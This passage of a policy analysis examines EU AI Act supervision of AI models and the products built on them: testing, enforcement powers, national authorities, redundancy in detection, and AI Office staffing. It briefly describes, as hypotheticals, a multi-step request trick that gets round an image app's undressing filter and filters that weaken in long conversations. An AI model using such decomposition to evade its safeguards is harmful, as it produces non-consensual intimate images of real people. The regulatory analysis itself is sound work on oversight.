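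The outcome also has to be reproducible without significant technical modification. Testers with access to the weights or the running system can get a model to do things that no customer could through the app. Such a result can help the AI Office decide what to investigate, but to use it against the product, the office would have to reproduce it through the app's normal interface.

The AI Office may not be able to run this test under its model powers. Article 92 allows evaluations to check compliance with the model rules or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, so very large numbers of sexual images of real people might qualify as a systemic risk. But a specialised image model may well fall below the computing threshold for systemic risk. The office can avoid this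 problem by testing the app under its product powers. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, lets authorities acquire samples under a cover identity, which for an app could mean taking out an ordinary subscription.

The procedure from there is fairly clear. The AI Office would order the company to keep its logs, demand its safety tests by formal decision, open an investigation, and either accept commitments from the company or find a breach. Some of the recognised safeguards are changes to the model's training, so an order to comply could in practice force the company to retrain its model or use a different one.

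Joint supervision helps in such a case because the staff who found the problem can explain it to the staff who test the app without a formal transfer between authorities. It is less clear that joint supervision would reveal the problem sooner. The closest real case began with the product. The Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation concerned X's Grok tool and followed the appearance of manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material on the platform, which people could notice without a model evaluation. For this kind of harm, model tests may be more useful later, when the supervisor has to judge whether the company's fix will last.

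### A chatbot with dangerous cyber abilities

Suppose the AI Office found that the model behind a general chatbot can break into a well-defended company network, as OpenAI's Astra models did in AISI's simulation. This finding would be more serious than the one in the image example, but it would give the AI Office a much weaker case against the product.

None of the nine practices banned by the European Commission's *AI Act* concerns help with hacking. A dangerous chatbot can also comply with the transparency rules. The high-risk requirements for sensitive uses do not start until December 2027, and even then a general chatbot will not be high-risk merely because its model is dangerous, since the classification depends mainly on what the maker intends the product for. The cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, in Article 15, would also help little, because it protects the system from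 attackers, while the worry here is about attacks on other people.

Article 79 covers products that pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A chatbot that could help someone shut down a hospital's computers might well qualify. But under the article, the authority must evaluate whether the product complies with the Act, and it may order a correction or withdrawal only if it finds a breach. The AI Office would therefore still lack a rule that the chatbot breaks.

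Article 82 covers products that are dangerous despite complying with the Act, but only if they are high-risk systems. From December 2027, the AI Office will be able to use the article against a compliant recruitment tool that endangers people, but not against a general chatbot that runs on the same model, even though the chatbot gives its users far more freedom.

The AI Office could argue, more boldly, that it can order a chatbot's maker to remove a danger without proving any breach of the AI Act. The general market surveillance law lets authorities order a company to end a breach or to eliminate a risk, and Article 75a gives the office those powers. In recital 33, the legislators confirmed that the office may use general powers that the new articles do not restrict. The company would reply that Article 82 already settles when an authority may act against a compliant AI product, and that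 it covers only high-risk systems. The company probably has the better argument, because a specific rule normally prevails over a general one.

The effective remedy is therefore action against the model. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks already applies, the Commission names cyber offence as one of those risks, and the Commission can act under Article 93 without a breach. It could also require measures that leave the model itself unchanged. The Code of Practice lists input and output filters and access limited to vetted users among the possible safety measures. For example, the Commission could require a provider to strengthen the cyber filters in front of its model, and users would notice the difference in the chatbot. If a company justifies releasing a model by pointing to its filters, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1, evidence that the filters fail is also evidence about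 whether the company has met its duties for the model.

This route affects more products than a product case would. An order about the chatbot would not change outside apps that use the same model, but a filter that screens all traffic to the model affects them too. The route is limited for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply with the model rules.

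The new power over products thus adds least where the potential harm is greatest. For cyber risks, it would mainly help the AI Office gather evidence. The office has no power to enter premises in a case about a model, but an inspection about a chatbot might turn up records of how often its filters failed, which would be relevant to such a case. The office would need a genuine question about the product, because a court would be unlikely to accept an inspection that used the chatbot as a pretext.

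### From the product back to the model

A supervisor of both should also be able to learn about the model from failures in the product. The most obvious channel is the new Article 75(1a), which has providers of high-risk products in the AI Office's remit report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The office then passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. This channel will carry no reports until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, and even then it will not cover general chatbots.

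The AI Office learns of incidents with general chatbots through the model rules. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI system, meaning a product. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office, so a company that makes both the chatbot and the model reports on the chatbot as a model provider. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for the first report, depending on the harm.

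Other people can also report problems to the office. The Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for firms that build on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Reports from these firms may be especially valuable because they may see weaknesses in a model that filters hide in its maker's own chatbot.

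If an incident suggests that a provider has underestimated a risk, the AI Office can request the provider's test records under Article 91 and evaluate the model again under Article 92. It can also reopen a closed case about a model if the systemic risks have changed significantly. But the Act does not require it to re-evaluate a model after an incident. The Code puts the first responsibility on the provider, which should revise its Model Report after a serious incident or a major change in how products use the model.

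Testers can also learn from a product incident which conditions to recreate. A model may pass its safety tests but later fail in a chatbot with a long memory, or with a tool the testers did not give it. If the testers have the chatbot's logs, they can rebuild that set-up and find out whether the fault lies in the model, the tool or the combination. This may be the most useful thing joint supervision offers for frontier risks, because the provider may not have anticipated the combination that failed in its Model Report.

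### Limits on reusing information

A company might object if the AI Office demanded documents to check whether it was meeting its duties for a model, then used them to fine the maker of a chatbot built on that model, even if the company made both. The office must state the purpose of each request, and the Act does not expressly say how far it may depart from that purpose. Article 75a(8) gives a partial answer by allowing the office to use information from product investigations only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which is broad enough to include enforcing the model rules. There is no matching clause for information about models.

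In *Dow Benelux* (1989), an EU competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use documents from an inspection for any purpose other than the stated one, but may open a new inquiry to check what it happened to learn. If the Court took the same view of the AI Act, the AI Office could open a product investigation based on a finding about a model, but would have to request the evidence again. It could avoid that delay by naming both purposes in its first request, if it had good reason for both.

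Confidentiality is probably a smaller obstacle. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, but it does not forbid officials in the same office from using them for their work under the Act. The article's data rules could still cause trouble, because authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. An office that deletes its test results when a model case closes may not have them when a product case begins a year later.

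The barrier between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act is firmer. According to recital 32, officials may use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. In the X case, an AI Act investigation of Grok could not use what the Commission has learned about the tool since January without the company's consent, and a company under investigation has little reason to give it. Recitals are not binding, but Article 75a(8) is. It keeps information from AI Act product investigations out of Digital Services Act cases and does not mention consent.

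Officials can partly work around the barrier. Digital Services Act enforcers may ask the AI Office for its opinion on the outcome of a risk assessment under the AI Act, and either team can use its own law to demand documents the company has already given the other. Requesting documents twice takes time and weakens the Commission's argument that it should supervise AI on platforms for the sake of coherence.

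In a product case, Article 75d also gives the company a right to see the file, on terms that protect business secrets. The AI Office's internal documents are exempt, but the office can hardly fine a company based on test results without showing how it got them. Once the company knows the test prompts, it can train its next model to pass. In model cases, the Commission can limit full access to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

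There seems to be no public information on whether the staff who work on models and the staff who work on products share their files. Articles 75 to 75d do not require them to inform each other. There are also good reasons to keep some material within a small group, since a detailed record of how a model carried out a cyberattack could help an attacker. Much of the expected gain therefore depends on internal practices that outsiders cannot check, such as whether a product inspector may open a Model Report without special permission.

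### What the 2024 text already allowed

Hardly any of this depends on the AI Office being the only supervisor. The 2024 text already contained the powers in Articles 91 to 93 and the AI Office's powers over products from the model's own provider, so the connection that supporters of the reform praise largely existed before the reform.

The reform gave the AI Office an explicit procedure for the later steps: opening an investigation, accepting commitments, fining a product's maker and imposing daily penalties. The Office can also now follow a finding from one company in a group to another. These are improvements, because a finding is of little use to an office that is unsure how to act on it. But the legislators could have added the same procedure without excluding national authorities.

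The new ban on intimate images may matter just as much in practice, because it provides a product rule under which regulators can act on one kind of finding about a model. The ban would have had the same effect under national supervisors. National supervisors can ask the AI Office to request information about a model on their behalf, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, although that is likely to be slower than asking a colleague.

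### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to model providers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August.

The Commission's statements support the earlier date, though they do not name the day. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that it had used the powers for the first time "this week". Both that article and MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* had reported the requests by 26 August, which rules out the 29th. The later date may come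 from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes alongside the Commission's confirmation of 1 September.

One set of questions covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and summaries of training data. The Commission said more than 30 companies had received requests but did not name them. Mondaq applies that figure only to the copyright questions, so considerably fewer companies may have had to answer the safety questions.

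According to Euractiv, the requests followed the summer's security incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had reported to the EU under the AI Act. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not established any infringement, according to Arab48. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

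All these steps concerned models. By early December 2026, no finding about a model was publicly known to have led to a case against a product. This is weak evidence about whether such findings can lead to product cases, because the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months and the ban on intimate images had just begun to apply.

The procedure for product cases was also unfinished. The Commission had adopted its rules for model cases on 20 July, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the reprint of the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The Commission published draft rules for product cases only on 12 October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, by the journalist Luis Rijo (2026), says that under this draft companies would see the full file only through outside advisers.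 It also says that the AI Office has five years to impose a fine, and that each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

The consultation closed on 9 November. The responses included the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year but does not appear to have done so by early December. The AI Office can open an investigation without the rules, but a company facing a fine would then have more room to dispute how it may see the evidence and when the time limit runs out.

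## What one reading of the law gains over 27 national ones

The ban on generating intimate images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026. The AI Office enforces it against the products in its remit and national authorities enforce it against all others, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. They all apply the same text because an EU regulation takes effect directly in every member state. Supporters of a single supervisor rightly argue that the same text can still produce different results. It is less clear how much removing those differences would improve oversight.

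### How one text produces different results

Whether an app breaks the ban can depend on whether its safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". The European Union's legislators said that this should be judged by the specific system and the state of the art, but gave no figure. Suppose testers find that an app lets through one forbidden request in 500. One authority might compare this with the app's competitors and conclude that the company is doing as well as anyone can. Another might calculate that a million such requests a month would produce 2,000 images of real people, and order the company to improve its safeguards. Both could defend their reading in court. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, but it is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so the authorities don't yet have a final version.

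How the law is read also depends on the supervisor, and member states have chosen very different ones. Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2025) listed 15 authorities, including the central bank, the media regulator, the data protection commission and the railway regulator. France plans to involve 14 bodies, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, while Poland and Lithuania have each chosen one, and Poland is building its institution from scratch. An official trained in data protection will probably look first at consent, and a product safety inspector at test reports. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a far higher total, but it also says that member states had notified their authorities as required, which later counts contradict, so its figure should be treated with caution.

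Many differences between national authorities come from staffing and priorities, not from how they interpret the law. An authority with few AI specialists will mostly answer complaints, while a larger one can buy products and test them. One country may put children's use of chatbots first and another recruitment software, and a company whose product is a low priority may never hear from a regulator.

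Penalties vary too. The Act sets maximum fines, but each member state writes its own penalty rules, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. In some legal systems, courts impose the fines instead of the authority. Two authorities could therefore agree that a company broke the law and still treat it very differently.

Few national authorities have been able to make decisions under the AI Act yet, so conflicting decisions are still a prediction. The evidence for divergence is mainly that countries have organised themselves differently.

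### Countries with nobody to read the law

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* surveyed national plans and found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The most recent count, from 9 November 2026, is in *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (2026), a report by the Greek business outlet Oikonomikos Tachydromos. Fifteen months after the deadline, 11 of the 27 states had made final designations. Ten others had taken provisional decisions that still needed formal approval, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not named any authority.

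Countries were slow to put the required authorities in place during 2026, although the two counts here measure different things. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight countries on the Commission's list of single points of contact, the offices through which national authorities deal with the Commission. On 17 June, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a Future of Life Institute website, counted nine countries with both required authorities, 12 with partial arrangements and six with none.

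Germany had suggested a later deadline for settling national supervisory structures, or a pause before the Commission acted against countries that missed it. Ireland supported considering this suggestion further, according to the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). The final regulation did not change the deadline. In November Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the countries that had missed it.

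These gaps make a stronger case for central supervision than differences of interpretation do. In Bulgaria, the AI Office can supervise a model maker's chatbot today, but no Bulgarian authority can inspect an outside firm's app. This advantage will shrink as countries fill these gaps. The argument is also about capacity, so it would equally support an AI Office that stepped in only where a national authority was missing.

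### Who makes the argument

The Commission included consistency among its reasons for the reform. In recital 3 of the final regulation, the legislators wrote that the amendments aim for "effective, simple and uniform application". The draft that governments commented on in February 2026 had only "effective and simple", so "uniform" was added during the negotiations.

The legislators used stronger language in recital 40, which refers to "divergent interpretation and uneven application of the rules across Member States". They were discussing late standards and guidance there, and they proposed publishing them on time. In recital 31, on the AI Office's exclusive competence, they cited coherence but did not mention divergent readings. They evidently did not see a single supervisor as the only way, or even the main way, to achieve a single reading of the law.

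Outside the EU institutions, CMS warned that the decentralised approach might fragment regulation. Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's minister of justice and digital affairs, went further than the Omnibus and called for central supervision at EU level, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She said Estonia and the Finnish prime minister had been leading efforts on the issue. She was answering criticism of Estonia's own delay and expected the necessary decisions only after the next parliament takes office. Central supervision would also spare a small country from having to find the specialists.

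### Lower costs and better oversight

People who praise consistency are often thinking of lower costs for companies. A company that deals with one supervisor can prepare one set of documents and build one version of its product. Governments save as well. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates that the new supervision and a testing scheme would require 53 full-time staff, and sets this against the work that national authorities would no longer have to do. The Commission published savings only for the package as a whole, so nobody can tell how much of them comes from having a single reading of the law. A company might spend what it saves on safety testing, but the law doesn't require it to.

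Equal protection for users does strengthen oversight. A chatbot's filters should not be weaker in Sofia than in Paris just because Bulgaria has no inspector. But users benefit only where the AI Office is stricter than their national authority would have been, and they may lose protection where it is more lenient.

Consistency can also remove a company's incentive to settle where enforcement is mildest. The worry that companies will do this comes largely from data protection, where the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, so a company that chooses where to put its headquarters also chooses its main supervisor. But the AI Act has always let any national authority act against a product on its own market, wherever the maker is based, so a company that moved to a lenient country would still have had 26 other authorities to deal with.

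Location still mattered, though, because an authority that wants to search an office in another country needs help from the authority there, and a reluctant host can slow the case down. The reform largely removes that problem for products in the AI Office's remit, since the Office can carry out inspections anywhere in the Union and national authorities must assist it. This improves oversight, but by less than the comparison with data protection suggests. A company can also still change its product's supervisor by switching between its own model and someone else's.

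### Two examiners for the same bank

The best evidence that supervisors apply identical rules differently comes from American banking. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, studies banks chartered by US states. Each bank answers to its state's regulator and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. For many of these banks, state and federal examiners alternate inspections, usually 12 or 18 months apart.

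Both use the CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious trouble. It covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

Because the rotation follows a schedule fixed in advance, regardless of a bank's condition, the economists could compare each bank's ratings under both regulators. Any systematic difference should then come from the examiners. Comparing the two regulators' average ratings would reveal little, because the one that looks stricter might just have weaker banks.

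Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners were more lenient and also raised ratings more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades. Banks also reported worse assets, lower returns and more capital relative to their risks when federal examiners were in charge.

Because a tougher examiner is not necessarily a better one, the economists also looked at later outcomes. They found that leniency by state regulators was associated with more bank failures and lower repayment of government aid. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it relies on comparisons between states, which differ in many other ways. State examiners seem to have been more lenient partly because they gave more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources explained some of the gap. The economists found no evidence that examiners went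 easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there.

The professional examiners in the study differed by a factor of nearly two, even though they shared a manual and a five-point scale. Authorities applying the AI Act have no scale for deciding what "reasonable and adequate" means, so they could well differ more.

The finding that the central supervisor was tougher is much harder to apply to AI. A state regulator had reason to worry about how a downgrade would affect local lending. A Bulgarian authority has no such reason to go easy on an American chatbot, although a French authority might want to protect Mistral, a French model maker. The Commission wants European industry to be competitive, and could give weight to the European economy as state examiners did to their local economies.

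Banks also fail often enough for researchers to check, years later, which supervisors' ratings were too lenient. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and if a supervisor is too lenient about a rare and severe risk, people may not notice the mistake until the harm occurs.

The study is not evidence for a sole supervisor either, because it compared examiners within a system of two supervisors and did not test whether banks would have been safer under one. The economists could measure leniency only because two authorities examined the same bank. If the AI Office is lenient towards model makers' products, there will be no second rating to compare with its own.

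### The same fault in two apps

Suppose a model maker sells a chatbot that edits photographs, and a rival firm pays to use the same model in its own photo app. Both products refuse a direct request to undress the person in a picture but comply if the user asks for the same change in five small steps. The model, the fault and the harm are identical, but different authorities handle the two cases.

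| | The model maker's chatbot | The rival's app |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open a case | The AI Office | The national authority of any country where the app is available |
| Reach of an order to correct the fault | The whole EU | The whole EU if the firm complies; if it refuses, restrictions start in one country |
| Who settles a disagreement between authorities | Nobody, since only one can decide | The Commission |
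| Penalties | Set by the AI Office within the Act's limits | Set under national rules within the same limits |
| Court review | EU courts | National courts, which can ask the Court of Justice what the law means |

If a Polish authority finds the rival's app in breach, the firm gets at most 15 working days to correct it, and must do so throughout the Union. If the firm refuses, the authority can restrict the app in Poland and notify the Commission and the other countries. When the breach concerns a banned practice, they have 30 days to object. If there is no objection, every country must take similar measures. If there is one, the Commission decides within 60 days whether the Polish measure was justified.

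The existing procedure therefore already produces one answer when authorities disagree openly, and that answer comes from the Commission, which contains the AI Office. But an authority notifies the others only when it takes action. If the Polish authority finds the same app's filters adequate, or never examines the app, it has nothing to notify. The maker's chatbot could end up with better filters while the rival's app stays as it was.

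Some of the difference between the two outcomes might be legitimate, because safeguards have to be reasonable for the specific system. A company that runs a chatbot through its own website can watch for users who try the five-step trick more easily than one that distributes software for people to run themselves. Different outcomes are much harder to justify for two hosted apps with the same functions. From outside, it may be difficult to tell whether their supervisors have adapted the rule to the product or disagree about the rule itself.

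National authorities still supervise most businesses that use products overseen by the AI Office. If a photo studio deliberately uses the maker's chatbot to produce such images, for example, the studio itself breaks the ban, and its national authority handles that part of the case. One model can still have 28 supervisors, counting the AI Office and one authority per country. The true number is higher because Ireland has 15 authorities and France plans to have 14.

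The reform changes less for frontier risks than this example suggests, because the rules on systemic risk already had a single enforcer and so a single reading. The reform instead makes the treatment of model makers' products more uniform under the bans, the transparency rules and, from December 2027, most of the high-risk requirements.

### When the single reading is wrong

A single reading also spreads any mistake to every country. Suppose the AI Office tests a filter only with direct requests, misses the five-step trick, and accepts the filter. Every model maker then learns that blocking direct requests is enough, and people in all 27 countries get the weaker protection at once.

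Suppose that any authority has a 20% chance of reading the law too laxly, and that national authorities err independently. The 20% is invented, but the pattern holds for other figures.

| | One supervisor | 27 independent supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of countries with a lax reading | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that every country has one | 20% | Practically zero |
| Chance that at least one country has one | 20% | 99.8% |

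On average, people are equally well protected with one supervisor or 27. A single supervisor interprets the law correctly or incorrectly for every country at once. With 27 supervisors, some will almost certainly get it wrong, but it is almost impossible that all of them will.

Whether the average or the weakest protection matters more depends on the harm. With intimate images, the damage grows roughly with the number of people exposed, so the average across countries matters most. With cyberattacks, an attacker needs only one country where the product's safeguards are weak, and can then target a hospital in any other. This favours a single supervisor if companies sell different versions in different countries. If they sell one version throughout the EU, one strict national authority can raise the standard for everyone, which favours having many authorities.

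Neither assumption is quite realistic. National authorities will read the same Commission guidelines, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for having many of them. The AI Office may also be wrong less often because it knows the models better. If its chance of error were 10%, the average would fall by half, and for most kinds of harm that would outweigh the risk of a uniform mistake. The case for one reading therefore depends on whether the AI Office is more competent than a typical national authority, which uniformity alone does not ensure.

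The EU courts can correct the AI Office's mistaken readings of the law, but only when someone sues. They can annul its decisions and cancel, reduce or increase its fines. A company that thinks a decision too strict has both a motive and clear standing to challenge it. The company has little reason to challenge a decision that is too lenient, and a member of the public can usually do so only by showing that the decision affects them directly and individually, which is difficult. A national government does not need to show this and could ask the court to annul a decision that closes a case, although governments rarely sue the Commission over a single company's product.

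The Commission has said that people can also enforce the ban directly in court, The Brussels Times reported. A national judge who is unsure what "reasonable and adequate" means can ask the Court of Justice, whose answer then guides every authority in the Union, including the AI Office. This could correct a reading that is too lax, but it requires a victim willing to sue and usually takes more than a year, during which a model maker may have replaced the product several times.

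The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, can act faster but has less power. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, governments compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices, according to Uuk, and the next meeting is due in early March. The Board can issue opinions and recommendations, and the Commission must involve it when writing guidelines, but it cannot overturn a decision in an individual case. The AI Office also runs the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda, so a government that wants the Board to discuss a mistake by the Office has to raise it through the Office's staff.

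## What happens when the only supervisor misses a problem

A supervisor can read the law correctly and still overlook a fault. Suppose a chatbot's filters weaken in very long conversations, but the AI Office's testers only hold short ones. Under the 2024 text, an inspector in Warsaw might have held a longer conversation and had at least an arguable right to act on what she saw. Now she can only ask the AI Office to investigate. How much protection this change removed depends on how often national inspectors would have found such faults, and on how much their findings would have overlapped with the AI Office's and with each other's.

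### The value of a second look

The classic defence of duplication in government is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the American political scientist Martin Landau. He began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau argued that reformers who abolish overlapping agencies as wasteful may be removing the same kind of protection. Unreliable parts can form a reliable whole, as long as one part's failure does not cause the others to fail.

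If each of n authorities finds a fault with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 27 authorities independently has a 10% chance of detecting a fault, the chance that at least one detects it is about 94%. With only three authorities, it is about 27%. The 10% and the other rates in the calculations below are invented, because nobody has measured how often a market surveillance authority finds a fault in a chatbot.

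The same formula applies to false alarms. If each of the 27 authorities has a 2% chance of wrongly finding fault with a sound product, the chance that at least one does so is 42%.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which any one of several people can approve a project with organisations in which everyone has to approve it. The first kind accepts more good projects but also more bad ones. Which kind is better depends on how many of the proposed projects are good and how much is lost by accepting a bad project or rejecting a good one.

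If 27 authorities can each issue an order against a product, they will issue more justified orders, and more unjustified ones, than an organisation in which several people must agree first. The AI Office may work like such an organisation internally, because a tester who finds a fault has to convince more senior officials before the office acts. If three people must agree, and each independently supports a justified case 80% of the time, only 51% of justified cases lead to action. A second authority would give the remaining cases another route to an order.

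### When authorities miss the same things

The 94% figure assumes that the 27 authorities work independently, which is unrealistic. Inspectors who rely on the same company documents will tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that in half of all cases the documents are so misleading that no authority can find the fault, and that in the other half each authority has a 20% chance of finding it. Each authority still finds 10% of faults on average, but the chance that at least one of the 27 finds a given fault falls to about 50%, and adding another hundred authorities would not raise it above 50%.

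Small authorities may also rely on tests by larger ones. If the 27 authorities carry out only three separate examinations between them, the 27% figure for three authorities applies. That figure may be more accurate for frontier products, since six countries had not named an authority by November 2026.

Authorities may also wait for each other to act, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that several authorities know about a fault, and that for each of them the burden of acting is half the benefit of having the fault corrected. An authority on its own would always act. In the standard solution, where all follow the same strategy and cannot coordinate, the chance that at least one acts is 75% with two authorities and 51% with 27.

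National authorities can coordinate, so this probably overstates the problem. But a small authority considering an expensive case against an American company has good reason to hope that a larger country will go first. Making one office solely responsible removes the temptation to wait, which is a safety argument for having a single supervisor. The European Commission did not make this argument in its proposal.

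### How good a sole supervisor has to be

A single supervisor finds more faults than a group of authorities if its detection rate is higher than 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives this threshold.

| Detection rate of each authority | 3 independent authorities | 10 independent authorities | 27 independent authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 42% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 75% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
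| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.8% |

The AI Office could fairly easily exceed the figures in the first column for some faults. Its testers can demand access to a model's weights and run it without filters, while a national inspector with an ordinary subscription would have almost no chance of finding a dangerous ability that the filters hide. But an inspector in Ljubljana might well be more likely than the AI Office to notice a chatbot that gives misleading answers only in Slovenian. One detection rate for all faults is therefore not enough to settle the matter.

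The table is also slightly unfair to the 2024 arrangement, which already gave the AI Office powers over these products. The alternative to one supervisor was the AI Office plus whatever the national authorities added. If q is the AI Office's detection rate, the combined chance of finding a fault is:

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

A backup supervisor helps most when the main supervisor is weak. Suppose the AI Office finds 60% of faults and the national authorities are equivalent to three independent supervisors that each find 10%. The AI Office and the national authorities together find 71%, so excluding the national authorities lowers the share found by 11 percentage points. If the AI Office finds 90%, excluding them lowers it by less than three points.

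If each authority has a 2% false-alarm rate, the three extra authorities that add those 11 points also raise the chance of an unjustified order against a sound product from 2% to about 8%. If one product in 100 has a serious fault, the backup is worthwhile only if missing a fault does at least 53 times as much harm as an unjustified order. If one in ten has a serious fault, about five times as much is enough. A factor of 53 is plausible for a chatbot that helps someone shut down a hospital's network, but much less so for one that fails to disclose that it is a machine. The Commission can also overrule an unjustified national restriction when another country objects, which reduces the harm from false alarms.

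The backup could also make the AI Office less careful. In this example, if having other authorities as backup lowered the office's own detection rate from 60% to below 45%, the whole system would find fewer faults than the office would have found alone.

### Who works at the AI Office

There is no public figure for the share of problems the AI Office detects, but its staffing gives some idea of what it can do. The European Commission says the office has more than 125 staff in six units. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament before August 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

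Many of the others do not supervise anyone, since the AI Office also promotes research and innovation. The units that matter most here, the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, had 71 people between them in the summer, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, a little below Virkkunen's figure. On either count, a few dozen people have to evaluate frontier models for the whole Union, and they are also the obvious people to advise on the products.

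The European Commission wrote that current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision" and estimated that the reform would need 53 full-time posts. It planned to fill 15 of these by moving existing staff: five contract staff with legal and procedural expertise, five officials, three people for the regulatory sandbox and two for IT and administration. It did not describe any of the 15 as testers, so most of the technical expertise for product cases would have to come from the 38 new posts.

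That estimate was made for the draft law, which had fewer exceptions than the final one and no ban on generating intimate images, so the real need could be higher or lower. The timing is a clearer problem. The Commission budgeted for the extra staff from the middle of 2026, but Politis reported that it expected about 40 additional posts in the two units to become available during 2027. If these are mostly the posts in the estimate, the AI Office received its exclusive competence months before the staff needed to exercise it.

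The kind of contract matters too. Of the 53 posts, 48 were for contract staff or experts on loan from national administrations. In recital 29 of the final regulation, EU legislators asked for enough "permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise". They also added a paragraph to Article 64 requiring adequate resources for the AI Office, but this requirement is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee a particular number of posts.

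Adding 40 posts to the present 71 would give 111, and outside estimates of what the office needs are considerably higher. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These targets are judgements, since nobody knows yet how many cases the office will have, but they come from people who broadly want the AI Act to work.

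More staff would not solve every problem. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* If the AI Office cannot get access to a model, no other EU authority can use the AI Act's powers over AI models to get it.

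Article 75a gives the AI Office other ways to expand its capacity. The office may appoint outside experts and auditors, borrow specialists from national authorities with their agreement, and ask those authorities to investigate on its behalf. It may also recover the costs of its work on breaches from the companies responsible. These powers let it bring back some of the national inspectors whom the reform excluded, but only after it has decided where they should look. An inspector following the office's instructions is unlikely to test long conversations if nobody at the office has thought to test them.

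### One queue for models and products

A sole supervisor that finds a fault may still take a long time to deal with it. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in years, is one divided by the office's yearly capacity minus the number of cases it receives each year. If an office can finish ten cases a year, the average case takes six months when it receives eight a year, one year when it receives nine, and two years when it receives nine and a half.

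If the office was already busy, a modest number of product cases could cause long delays to model cases. The new ban on generating intimate images could easily have this effect, because anyone can recognise such an image and complain about it, while few people outside a laboratory can tell that a model has become better at evading its monitoring.

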